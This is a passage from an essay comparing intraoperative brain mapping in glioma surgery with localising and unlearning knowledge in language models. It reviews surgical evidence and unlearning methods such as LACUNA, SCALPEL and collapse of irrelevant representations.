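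Scans of brain activity help locate what must be spared, but not precisely enough. Functional MRI follows changes in blood flow while the patient does a task, and magnetoencephalography detects the magnetic fields of active nerve cells. Chen and colleagues, who set out the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) mapping protocol in June 2026, cite studies in which functional MRI placed a function a median of 5 to 10 mm from where stimulation found it, and magnetoencephalography 12 to 19 mm. Those errors are at least as large as the margin UCSF surgeons leave around a language site. The brain also shifts once the skull is open and fluid drains away, so a scan from before the operation no longer lines up with what the surgeon sees.

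The surgeon Hugues Duffau raises a more basic objection in *The future of neurosurgical oncology lies in cognitive neurosciences* (2026), which is that functional MRI can't distinguish areas a patient needs from areas whose work other parts of the brain could take over. An area may be active during a task without being necessary for it. Stimulation tests necessity better because it briefly disrupts the area. Most surgeons still use scans to plan the opening in the skull and to decide where to stimulate.

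### What happens during the operation

Before surgery, the patient names pictures, reads single words and makes up sentences, and the team drops every item the patient has trouble with. At UCSF, a patient who misnames more than 35% of the pictures first receives drugs to reduce brain swelling, and can have the awake operation only if the score improves.

The scoring rule explains this caution. Surgeons test each site at least three times and usually call it positive if the patient fails on two of three trials. Suppose that a patient makes mistakes at random in a share $e$ of trials, with no current at all. A site that has nothing to do with language will then look positive with probability

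$$P = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3.$$

If a patient gets 10% of the items wrong without stimulation, the rule wrongly marks about 3% of non-language sites as positive. If the patient gets 35% wrong, it wrongly marks 28%, and the surgeon would leave tumour behind to protect tissue that does nothing for language. The rule can also miss real language sites. If the current interrupts naming at a site only half the time, that site has an even chance of testing negative.

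Most language patients at UCSF sleep while the surgeon opens the skull, wake for the mapping and sleep again afterwards. The surgeon tests spots about 1 cm apart, using a probe with two tips 5 mm apart that keep the current between them. The current starts at 2 milliamps (mA) and lasts three or four seconds while the patient counts or names a picture. If nothing happens, the surgeon raises the current, up to 4 mA. The surgeon never tests the same spot twice in a row. A neuropsychologist listens for speech that stops, names the patient can't find, related but wrong words and garbled sounds, and the surgeon puts a numbered tag on each positive site.

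Too much current can set off a seizure, and the patient's mistakes then don't show what the spot under the probe does. Electrodes on the brain can detect the first sign, a burst of activity that outlasts the stimulus, and the surgeon then lowers the current by 1 mA. Iced fluid on the brain's surface usually stops a seizure that has begun. *Awake craniotomy for operative treatment of brain gliomas* (Zele, Velnar and colleagues, 2023) reports seizure activity in eight of 24 patients in a series from Ljubljana, but only one of the eight could not continue the tests.

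After mapping the surface, the surgeon enters through negative sites and works downwards. Bundles of fibres below the surface connect one area to another, and cutting a bundle can abolish a function even if the areas at both ends are intact. The surgeon therefore alternates between removing a little tissue and stimulating the wall of the cavity while the patient keeps talking. Most of the lasting deficits that Chen and colleagues see arise in this deeper part of the operation. They suspect that handling the fibres can injure them even without cutting.

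The positive sites then determine where the resection stops. UCSF surgeons leave 5 to 10 mm of tissue around each site on the brain's surface and 2 mm beside a positive fibre bundle.

Surgeons often find no positive site to guide them. They used to open a wide window in the skull and keep stimulating until they found one, because a map with no positive sites could mean that the current was too weak. Sanai and colleagues opened smaller windows and didn't keep searching if they found no positive site. Of the 3,281 spots they tested, 94.3% were negative, and they found no language site in 42% of the patients.

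This approach, called negative mapping, proved fairly safe. Lasting language deficits occurred in one of the 59 patients whose surgeons found no language site in the exposed part of the frontal lobe, and in two of the 129 with no site found in the exposed temporal lobe. Finding no site was therefore a dependable sign that surgery would not cause lasting harm. It was less dependable for temporary harm, since about a fifth of the frontal group had language trouble that later cleared up.

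### Estimating distance from the current

When surgeons map movement, stimulation can classify a spot as positive or negative and also give a rough distance to the motor fibres, which run from the surface of the brain to the spinal cord.

The surgeon switches to a probe with a single tip, whose current spreads outwards, and electrodes in the patient's face, arm and leg record any response in the muscles. A stronger current reaches more distant fibres. The weakest current that still produces a response, $I_{\min}$, therefore indicates how far away they are:

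$$\text{distance in mm} \approx I_{\min} \text{ in mA}.$$

If a muscle responds at 8 mA but not at 7, the fibres are about 8 mm away. Surgeons at UCSF start at 10 to 20 mA and begin to hold back when 2 to 5 mA produces a response. They repeat the test after removing every 2 to 3 mm of tissue. This leaves little room for error, because a surgeon who gets a response at 5 mA and then removes another 3 mm is only about 2 mm from the fibres. The Ljubljana surgeons used a similar rule, starting at 20 mA and no longer cutting in a given direction when 3 to 5 mA produced a response.

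The older two-tipped probe gives less warning because its current hardly spreads. Surgeons using it located the deep motor fibres in only 43% of 702 operations at UCSF. The single-tipped probe can also miss them. Zele and colleagues found the fibres in eight of the 11 patients they tested at up to 20 mA. By the rule above, the fibres in the other three should have been more than 2 cm away, but a failed test would have given the same result.

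UCSF surgeons therefore add a second check, stimulating the motor cortex itself throughout the operation and monitoring the size of the muscle response. If the response shrinks by more than half and doesn't recover, the patient will probably have lasting weakness. This check is less useful than a distance measurement because the response may shrink only after the injury.

None of these motor tests needs the patient's cooperation, so surgeons can do them under general anaesthesia. Language needs a patient who can talk.

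### One centimetre or none

Surgeons disagree about how close to a language site they can cut. The traditional margin of 1 cm rests largely on *Cortical localization of temporal lobe language sites in patients with gliomas* (Haglund, Berger and colleagues, 1994), a study of 40 patients with temporal lobe gliomas. The researchers compared several possible predictors of language deficits, including age, tumour size and the number of language sites. The distance between the edge of the resection and the nearest language site mattered most. Patients with a distance of more than 1 cm had significantly fewer permanent deficits.

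But the surgeons cut close to a language site when the tumour had grown close to it, and a tumour there may damage language whatever the surgeon does. Part of the margin also makes up for a coarse map. When the tested spots are 1 cm apart, the surgeon can't tell exactly where the function ends between a positive spot and its negative neighbour.

Gil-Robles and Duffau argued for operating right up to the functional sites in *Surgical management of World Health Organization Grade II gliomas in eloquent areas* (2010). Surgeons call an area "eloquent" if damage to it causes an obvious deficit. In the results they reviewed, fewer than 2% of patients had a permanent deficit, whether or not surgeons left a margin. Leaving no margin let surgeons remove more tumour, but more patients got temporarily worse after the operation and needed rehabilitation.

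The finding of equal safety is weaker than it sounds, because permanent deficits are so rare in both groups that a randomised trial would need more than 2,000 patients in each to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%. The evidence also concerns grade II gliomas, which grow slowly and give the brain years to reorganise.

The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Gil-Robles and Duffau's method depends on repeatedly stimulating the fibres below the surface during the resection, and they describe much of that technique as new. A surgeon who maps mainly the surface may need a centimetre's margin to protect untested fibres. The case for leaving no margin is therefore strongest when the tumour grows slowly and the team keeps mapping to the end. It is weaker for glioblastoma, because a patient who may live for little more than a year has less time to recover from a temporary loss of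 function.

Both sides have to allow for positive sites that the patient could manage without. Chen and colleagues no longer use awake mapping for the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. Stimulation there can make a surgeon stop too early, and the deficits caused by removing the area usually fade until they hardly affect the patient.

Duffau describes a lumberjack who had three awake operations for the same glioma over about eight years. The map changed between operations, which let the surgeon remove tissue further back each time. Stimulation shows which tissue a patient's brain is using during surgery, which can differ from the tissue it will need a few years later. Duffau's group has found that the fibres below the surface are the main limit on this kind of recovery.

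### How strong is the evidence for mapping?

A week after surgery, 22.4% of Sanai and colleagues' 250 patients had a new or worse language deficit. The share fell to 9.6% at one month, 2.4% at three months and 1.6% at six months (four of the 243 patients still alive). The study had no comparison group, and all the patients came from a single, very experienced centre.

In 2012, De Witt Hamer and colleagues pooled studies of mapping in all types of glioma. Chen and colleagues cite the result as evidence that mapping reduces deficits and allows more complete resections. *Awake craniotomy for resection of supratentorial glioblastoma* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that after operations with mapping, 47.9% of patients had early deficits and 6.4% had deficits that lasted more than three months. The rate of lasting deficits is four times the UCSF rate, partly because it covers every kind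 of neurological deficit and not just language. Pooling adds patients but doesn't remove the bias in the original studies, since hospitals that map may also have better surgeons or healthier patients.

For glioblastoma alone, Zhang and colleagues put the rate of lasting deficits after awake surgery at 1.9%, based on only 62 patients. Three of the 62 (4.8%) had lasting deficits, and all three were in the only series with more than ten patients. The pooled estimate is lower because of how it weights four tiny series with no lasting deficits, so it is a poor figure to quote to patients as their likely risk.

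Gerritsen, Zwarthoed and colleagues (2022) made a better comparison in *Effect of awake craniotomy in glioblastoma in eloquent areas (GLIOMAP)*. They matched 134 patients who had awake mapping with 402 similar patients who had surgery while asleep, at four hospitals in Europe and the United States. Three months after surgery, 22% of the awake group and 33% of the asleep group had got worse on a standard stroke scale. At six months the figures were 26% and 41%.

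Deficits caused by surgery tend to fade over that period, as they did in Sanai's patients. In this study, deficits became more common in both groups, so some probably came from the tumour growing back. Awake patients also lived longer, a median of 17 months against 14, but their tumours could already have been more treatable. Doctors had chosen who would be awake, and matching can only balance the factors that hospitals recorded.

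In most of this literature, the awake patients also had mapping and many of the asleep patients did not, so it is unclear whether wakefulness or mapping made the difference. *Surgical treatment for insular gliomas*, a review of tumours in a deep fold of the brain, makes this point about the studies that favour awake surgery. Nearly all of the review's own groups had some form of mapping or monitoring. The groups that had awake surgery had better function afterwards, but their surgeons removed less tumour.

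Abo-Elnour, Pichardo-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative efficacy of awake and asleep motor mapping in glioma*, pooled 25 studies covering 3,011 patients with tumours in motor areas. Surgeons used mapping in both the awake and asleep groups, so the comparison separates the effect of being awake from the effect of mapping. They removed about 92% of the tumour on average in each group. The risk of a lasting deficit was 1.33 times as high in the awake group, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.95. This is no clear difference, though the interval allows for a fairly large one in favour of sleep. Being awake therefore seems to add little to motor mapping, as one would expect if surgeons can learn what they need from a muscle twitch.

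These results don't carry over to language. *Impact of awake mapping on extent of resection* (2025) pooled studies of low-grade gliomas and found about a quarter as many late deficits in motor and language function after awake surgery as after surgery under general anaesthesia, with similar amounts of tumour removed. Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues (2026), in *Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas*, think awake surgery probably helps most near language areas, because surgeons have few ways to monitor language in a sleeping patient.

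Nowacka and colleagues also found fewer deficits after awake surgery, 13% against 21% at three months, but this is hardly independent support for GLIOMAP, because GLIOMAP was one of only two studies in the estimate. The only randomised trial in their review, a small study from 2007, favoured general anaesthesia on survival.

A larger randomised trial is under way in the Netherlands and Belgium. *The SAFE-Trial* is due to split 246 patients with suspected glioblastoma in or near eloquent areas equally between awake surgery with mapping and surgery under general anaesthesia. The main outcomes are the share of patients who worsen by at least one point on the stroke scale by six weeks and the share with no bright, contrast-enhancing tumour left on a scan. No results are out yet. BiotechHunter's *The SAFE-Trial* gives September 2026 as the planned completion date for the main outcomes and September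 2027 for the whole study. Those dates may have slipped, since Decentrialz's *The SAFE-Trial* dates the trial's record to November 2023.

Randomisation will stop doctors from choosing which patients are kept awake, which no earlier study of this size has done. But surgeons will operate on the sleeping patients without any mapping, so the trial can't separate the benefit of mapping from the benefit of being awake. Six weeks is also early to count deficits. In Sanai's series, 9.6% of patients had a language deficit at one month, and most of them later recovered. If mapping mainly prevents permanent harm, temporary deficits in both groups could hide part of the benefit. The trial's quality-of-life results at three and six months may be more informative.

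### Functions that the tasks leave out

A site that tests negative is negative only for the task the patient was doing during stimulation. *Distribution of Auditory and Visual Naming Sites* describes earlier studies in which patients named things from a picture or a spoken description. Stimulating the front of the temporal lobe tended to disrupt naming from a description but not from a picture. Stimulating further back disrupted both. A surgeon who showed only pictures would have seen no disruption at the front of the lobe and might have removed it. Most of those patients had epilepsy without a tumour, so the layout may differ in patients with glioma.

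Krašovec, Petovar and colleagues (2026) report in *Awake Glioma Surgery with Intraoperative Mapping* that most centres still rely on picture naming and counting tasks. Their teams in Slovenia used both and also listened to the patient's ordinary speech. Three months after surgery, six of 37 patients had worse language than before it. Nobody knows whether other tasks would have prevented this, because tumour growth and damage to untested fibres can both worsen language.

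People mostly talk in sentences, so Rapp, Pieperhoff and colleagues (2026) built tests of sentence comprehension, described in *A novel high-resolution test battery for language mapping in awake craniotomy*. The patient hears and reads a sentence, then picks which of two pictures matches it. "The woman who is pushing the girl is blond" is simple. "The woman who the girl is pushing is blond" has the same number of words but is harder to work out. Healthy people make no mistakes on either kind. Rapp and colleagues gave these tests, along with 11 standard ones, to 48 patients before and after awake surgery.

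| Tests | Median score before surgery | Median score after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, mostly single words | 97% | 94% |
| Simple sentences | 98% | 95% |
| Complex sentences | 79% | 65% |

On the standard tests, a typical patient looked almost unharmed. On complex sentences, the same group had trouble even before the operation and did much worse afterward, scoring not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These 48 patients may not be typical of the 464 who came for awake surgery, because only they had completed every test. Rapp and colleagues compared scores from before and after surgery, not responses to stimulation, so they have shown that standard tests miss a real loss, but not yet that mapping with complex sentences would prevent it.

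The same gap affects the evidence that mapping works. Sanai and colleagues mapped with counting, naming and reading, and afterwards tested patients on those tasks plus writing and repeating sentences. They noted milder problems, such as occasional wrong words, but didn't count them as aphasia or let them influence the resection. The 1.6% therefore includes only lasting deficits that this examination could detect. The stroke scale used in GLIOMAP and SAFE is no better at identifying a patient who can no longer follow a complicated sentence.

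AI developers face the same limit with a retain set, which may protect only the knowledge it covers. That is probably why CUT, an early unlearning method, did so much damage to models' knowledge of introductory virology.

Surgeons can't test everything, because the patient gets tired. At UCSF each stimulation lasts up to four seconds, with a pause of four to ten seconds before the next. Three trials at each of 13 sites, the average number in Sanai's series, take roughly five to nine minutes for one task at one level of current. Six extra tasks would add between half an hour and an hour, not counting tests of fibres below the surface. Testing in Ljubljana took 73 minutes on average, and two of the 24 patients became too exhausted to go on. Surgeons therefore choose tasks to suit the tumour's position, which brings back some of the dependence on anatomy that mapping was supposed to remove.

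UCSF's standard protocol covers movement and language but not working memory, planning or spatial awareness, although Chen and colleagues accept that mapping these could matter for a patient's quality of life. Duffau tests many functions together by having patients do several things at once, under time pressure, throughout the resection. Duffau also maps tumours on the right side of the brain, where surgeons have often operated without any mapping because language is usually on the left. Duffau reports severe permanent deficits in fewer than 1% of patients and good results in their later working lives, but these are Duffau's own patients, with no control group. When a patient fails a combined task, the surgeon knows that the site matters but may not know which function it serves.

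## How useful functions are located in a model

Surgeons find the tissue a patient needs by disabling small patches of brain with an electric current. Researchers can similarly disturb one component of a language model at a time and check which abilities fail. The components are usually attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). MLPs process each token separately and seem to hold most of a model's factual knowledge.

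### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation switches a component off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or noise. Researchers then give the model test questions. If the model now fails at translation but still does everything else, it probably needs that component for translation.

Activation patching instead replaces a component's signal with the one it produces for a different prompt. Suppose that a model completes "Michael Jordan played the sport of" with "basketball" and the same sentence about Babe Ruth with "baseball". Researchers run the Jordan prompt and save every component's output. They then run the Ruth prompt, but swap in the saved output of a single component. If the answer moves towards "basketball", that component carries information about the sport. Let $m$ be the log-probability of "basketball" minus that of "baseball". The effect of component $c$ is

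$$E(c) = \frac{m_{\text{patched}}(c) - m_{\text{Ruth}}}{m_{\text{Jordan}} - m_{\text{Ruth}}}.$$

If $E$ is one, swapping this component alone changes the answer completely. If $E$ is zero, the swap does nothing.

In causal tracing, a version of this test, the second prompt is a copy of the first scrambled with noise, and researchers look for components whose saved output restores the right answer. Testing every component separately is slow in a large model, so a faster method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

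### Mapping a copy of the model

A model is easier to map than a patient in several ways. Researchers work on a copy, so they can undo any damage, and the model doesn't get tired. They can also test more sites. Surgeons in the San Francisco language study tested an average of 13 sites per patient. The Wikipedia models that Wybitul and colleagues used to study entanglement have 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, and a researcher could ablate each of the 512 heads in turn and test the model on thousands of questions each time.

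But the map is harder to interpret. One component often contributes to several abilities, and one ability often depends on components in many layers. Also, if either of two heads can do the same job, ablating only one changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time wrongly marks both as safe to remove. Testing the 512 heads in pairs would reveal this, but it would take 130,816 tests, and testing them in groups of three would take more than 22 million.

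Models can also compensate after a removal. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) cites work by Lo and colleagues, who ablated the neurons for a concept and found that the model quickly relearned it by repurposing neurons with similar meanings. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, also from Sondej's group, lists ablating neurons among the methods that failed, although ablating individual weights worked much better.

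A map of a model's functions can also go out of date, as brain maps do in glioma patients between operations. Sondej's group located an unwanted circuit once and then attacked only that circuit. This worked well at first, but as unlearning changed the model, the original circuit no longer matched the one in use. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the same problem and finds that gradient-based methods are better at identifying the components that will matter after further training.

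### The dispute over whether location helps

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help a developer remove it more cleanly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that they could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from the one where existing methods had located it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argued that where a fact appears to be located depends on how researchers look for it. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the model's final answer, so they tend to pick out the components that turn stored knowledge into words. If a developer damages only those components, the knowledge remains and the model may express it another way. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the earlier layers that retrieve the fact.

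Guo and colleagues used a set of 1,567 athletes from three sports. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the athlete's sport from the model's activations. Like functional MRI, a probe shows where information is present but not whether the model uses it. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, since the model seemed to be looking up the sport there. They then trained three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, to give a false sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. The approaches they compared could each change the same number of weights, but in different places.

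Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then measured how much of the lost knowledge about the other half came back. As much as 63% came back after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Consistent with this, probes showed that early layers still represented the true sport for almost every athlete after edits guided by the final answer, while edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of it.

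The retraining result comes from a single task. On another set of facts, the models relearned almost nothing regardless of where the edits were made, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. The 20% figure is also below the one-third expected from guessing among three sports, presumably because the models kept repeating the false answers they had learned. The result therefore shows that the false answers lasted, but not necessarily that the true ones were gone.

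Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the idea in a different way. An MLP's output is a weighted sum,

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where the "value vectors" $v_i$ are fixed after training and the weights $m_i$ depend on the input. Many researchers think each value vector stores a piece of knowledge. Lee and colleagues used three published methods to find the 10% of value vectors most relevant to some facts about invented authors, and allowed unlearning to change only those. They scored each run by the trade-off between forgetting those facts and retaining others. A random 10% did slightly better than all three methods in one model (0.529 against 0.525 for the best of them) and clearly better in another (0.582 against 0.542).

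Perhaps the three methods had just looked in the wrong place, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right place. It had three steps:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the remaining facts by changing only those.
3. They unlearned those facts, in one run by changing the same vectors and in another by changing a different random 10%.

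Knowing the location made no clear difference. Across two models and four unlearning algorithms, the largest average gap in the trade-off score was 0.018, and no p-value was below 0.3. Lee and colleagues then trained the MLPs directly to reproduce the outputs of the model from the first step, which had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones.

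This experiment is well controlled, but Lee and colleagues judged the results by the models' answers and did not retrain the models to see whether the suppressed facts returned. An unlearning algorithm can block a fact at many points between the question and the answer, so it isn't surprising that suppression works equally well in many places. Guo and colleagues' main claim is about whether the fact returns, which this experiment didn't test.

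### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a set of models for measuring whether unlearning changes the right weights. They randomly chose 1,200 invented people from PANORAMA, an existing dataset, and divided them into six groups. They then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on these people's personal details, mixed with ordinary text. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, because the models could not memorise enough with 1% or 2%. Unlearning was meant to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

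After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues gave each weight a score $s$ for how much it had changed, or how far it had moved back towards its value before the model learned the details. Localisation precision is the probability that a weight holding the forgotten details scores higher than one that doesn't:

$$\text{precision} = P(s_{\text{inside}} > s_{\text{outside}}).$$

A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Boglioni and colleagues tested three published methods. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose where to edit, while SimNPO just trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. They also tested an "oracle", a simple method that combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set and could change only the correct weights. The table gives the results for unlearning email addresses in the smaller model.

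| Method | Localisation precision | Text of forgotten addresses still reproduced | Text of retained details reproduced | Change on easy science questions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −6 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −18 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | +2 |

Boglioni and colleagues used whichever scoring rule suited each method best, but the published methods were still hardly better than chance at changing the right weights. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses but reduced general ability. When the researchers retrained the models on other people's details, the oracle leaked the fewest addresses.

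They conclude that precise unlearning is more robust. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the oracle differed from the other methods in both algorithm and location. A fair test would also run the oracle's algorithm on the wrong weights, as Lee and colleagues did with their own algorithm. Precision also did not always predict leakage. SimNPO resisted retraining as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driving licences. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

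Other work suggests that where a model is edited affects how durable the removal is. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that ordinary unlearning barely alters the vectors that encode a concept, while directly ablating those vectors removes the knowledge and makes it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) edited only parts of such vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a vector into many simpler features, to find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, and reversed only those. One treated model kept 84.1% of its original accuracy on similar subjects, compared with 77.2% after unlearning with RMU. The researchers also found that the knowledge was harder to relearn than after the leading alternatives.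 But the method works only if the autoencoder has a clear feature for the concept, and a person has to check the selected features.

On present evidence, a developer who only wants a model to stop answering gains little from knowing where the knowledge is. The location probably matters more when someone may retrain the model, but nobody has shown this with the algorithm held fixed and the true location known. Adding a relearning test to Lee and colleagues' second experiment would show whether it does.

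### SCALPEL and low-rank ablation

Even if location matters, a developer may not be able to isolate an ability by choosing components, because each component does several jobs. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead look for a small change, spread over many layers, that removes one ability and leaves the rest. For each weight matrix $W_0$ they learn an addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

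where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fu and colleagues use $r = 2$. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, the change then depends on 8,192 numbers instead of about 4.2 million, and it can affect the output in only two directions.

Training tries to make the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Asked to translate "hello" into French, for example, it should find "adios" as likely as "bonjour". The main loss is the gap between the two log-probabilities,

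$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log p(\text{wrong}).$$

Three penalties limit the damage. The most important keeps the added matrices from having much effect on ordinary text, and the other two keep the matrices' entries small and mostly near zero. As published, the main loss keeps falling after the gap reaches zero and the model starts to prefer wrong answers, so the penalties and the length of training also have to keep that preference from growing too strong.

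Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with eight ways of locating an ability, including causal tracing and attribution patching. For each of the eight, they added noise to the ten components it ranked highest. The results differed most on a task that requires working out which person in a sentence receives something. Noise guided by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 11.1 to 104. The average score on 24 other abilities fell from 0.50 to 0.04. SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points, with perplexity at 11.2 and the average score at 0.49.

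This shows that a trained change does less damage than noise, which is a low standard. SCALPEL lowered translation accuracy by 20 points, and the best alternative lowered it by 18. Each test set had at most 40 questions, so the difference is about one question.

Fu and colleagues also take the success of such small changes as evidence that abilities occupy only a few directions in a model's weights. They point out that changes with $r = 8$ often removed less than changes with $r = 2$. But a change with $r = 8$ can do everything that one with $r = 2$ can, so the weaker results must come from the training and are weak evidence about the ability itself.

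The size of the learned change in each layer roughly shows where a function is located. Word forms depended most on early layers, sentence structure on later ones, and creative tasks on the last layers. However, the main experiments don't test whether a model can relearn a removed capability. Making a model equally likely to choose right and wrong answers may only hide its knowledge, and an attacker might easily reverse such a small change.

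### Collapse of irrelevant representations

Sondej and Yang start with what a model should keep, as a surgeon does when mapping language. In their example, an update that makes a model forget the capital of France affects its knowledge of the capital of Spain 84% as strongly.

The reason lies in how training calculates an update. For each token, the change to an MLP's weight matrix is proportional to

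$$g\,a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the activation coming into the MLP and $g$ is the gradient coming back from the loss. The activations for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" are nearly the same, so the change affects both facts. Only a small part of $a$ is specific to France.

Collapse of irrelevant representations removes the shared part before calculating the update:

1. Run the model on the forget set and save the activations and gradients at each MLP.
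2. Calculate their average and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Sondej and Yang assume that anything common to so many texts isn't specific to the hazardous facts.
3. Subtract from each activation the part that lies along the average, which leaves $a'$, and then the parts along the first 24 principal components $u_i$:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a' \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

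4. Do the same to the gradients with 36 components, and use what is left of both to update the weights.
5. Recalculate the components after each pass through the forget set, because they drift as the model changes.

The loss that supplies the gradients pushes each MLP's output on hazardous text away from its original direction. Sondej and Yang also train on a retain set and stop as soon as the model's loss on general encyclopaedia text rises by 0.1%.

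The 0.1% limit is very strict and comes from an experiment with 50 unlearning runs. When Sondej and Yang retrained the models, accuracy on hazardous questions rose no higher than it had been when the damage passed 0.1%, so anything forgotten before that point stayed forgotten. They suggest that unlearning which damages shared concepts is easy to undo because an attacker's own data will contain those concepts, and training on it will repair them. This could explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed a loss of up to 5%, recovered nearly everything. But Sondej and Yang found the limit by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and subjects.

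They tested the method on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, using questions from the WMDP hazard benchmark. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they retrained the model on some facts and measured its accuracy on others. After retraining, their method had lowered accuracy by 80 times as much as the best rival in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity, although they let the rivals do 30 times as much damage. These ratios are so large mainly because the rivals barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can fall by at most about 75 points before it reaches guessing level, so the 80-fold difference in biology means that the best rival lowered it by less than one point.

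The test also favoured the method because, for each benchmark question, Sondej and Yang generated three short sentences stating the tested fact and used them as the forget set. A developer has no list of every dangerous fact, and Sondej and Yang expect that real safety would require removing orders of magnitude more facts than the few hundred in their test. They also found that when they used ordinary unlearning to remove the Paris fact in English, only 54% of the effect carried over to German, 16% to Russian and 4% to Portuguese. A more selective update might carry over even less, so a developer would probably need a forget set in every language the model knows well.

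The method can't yet remove tendencies such as deceptiveness. The representations behind them are common in ordinary text, so the second step would treat them as harmless and protect them.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

Surgeons plan an operation before opening the skull. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to help developers plan unlearning in a similar way, by predicting which forget sets would cause the most damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned every set separately in two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with three algorithms.

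Perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on other subjects. With gradient ascent on Llama, the average increases were 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4 times. To compare forget sets, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the amount of forgetting:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{PPL}_{\text{other}}^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_{\text{other}}^{\text{before}})}{\log(\text{PPL}_{\text{forget}}^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_{\text{forget}}^{\text{before}})},$$

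where PPL is perplexity. If $\rho$ is zero, the other passages are unharmed. If it is one, they suffer as much as the target. The averages above give about 0.8 for the same subject and 0.5 for other subjects, which is very poor selectivity. The other two algorithms did far less damage.

Su and colleagues trained statistical models to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, their variety and the similarity between the forget set and the passages at risk. The most useful feature was the distance between the average meanings of these two sets. The damage was greater when the sets were closer.

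On a subject left out of the training, the best of three types of predictor explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the model and algorithm. But no type was best in every case, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand which to trust. With gradient ascent on Qwen, one type explained 75% of the variation and another only 26%. Su and colleagues suggest using the predictions to rank forget sets by risk, but they give conflicting figures, which make it hard to tell how good the ranking is. For the algorithm UNDIAL, they report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 in another for what appears to be the same test on Llama.

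Su and colleagues trained each predictor on the results of unlearning 90 forget sets from one model with one algorithm, so the method would save work only for a developer who expects many removal requests. The predictor's features describe the texts, not the model, which makes the method closer to an anatomy atlas than to a map of a particular patient's brain. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning can do about four times as much damage to one model as to another trained on the same text. A predictor built for one of those models would miss that difference when applied to the other.

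## How to measure what else is lost

Su and colleagues tried to predict unlearning damage in advance and measured it as a rise in perplexity. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it doesn't show what users can no longer do with the model. Collateral loss is a change in what a patient or user can do, and neither a brain scan nor a general benchmark measures that directly.

*Risk factors and prognostic implications of surgery-related strokes following resection* reports on patients who had high-grade gliomas removed. Nine of the 30 patients who had a stroke from the operation had new or worse weakness immediately afterwards, as did 30 of the roughly 208 patients without a stroke. Most of the strokes caused no new weakness, though some may have harmed other functions. Most of the patients with new or worse weakness had not had a stroke.

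### Coarse scales and finer measures

Most studies of glioma surgery rely on two short scales. The Karnofsky Performance Status rates how well someone copes with daily life, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. A person at 100 has no complaints, while a person at 70 can look after themselves but can't work. The National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), used in GLIOMAP and the SAFE trial, adds up points for problems such as a weak arm or lost vision, giving a total from 0 to 42.

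Both scales are quick to score, so researchers can use them with many patients. Gerritsen, Zwarthoed and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of maximal extent of resection on postoperative deficits*, used them to study 1,047 glioblastoma patients at four hospitals. They counted a patient as worse after a change of one NIHSS point or ten Karnofsky points. One NIHSS point can mean a slight droop of the face or mild trouble finding words, and the second would matter far more to a teacher. The hospitals also gave patients language tests three months after surgery, but the study's main outcomes are based on the two scales.

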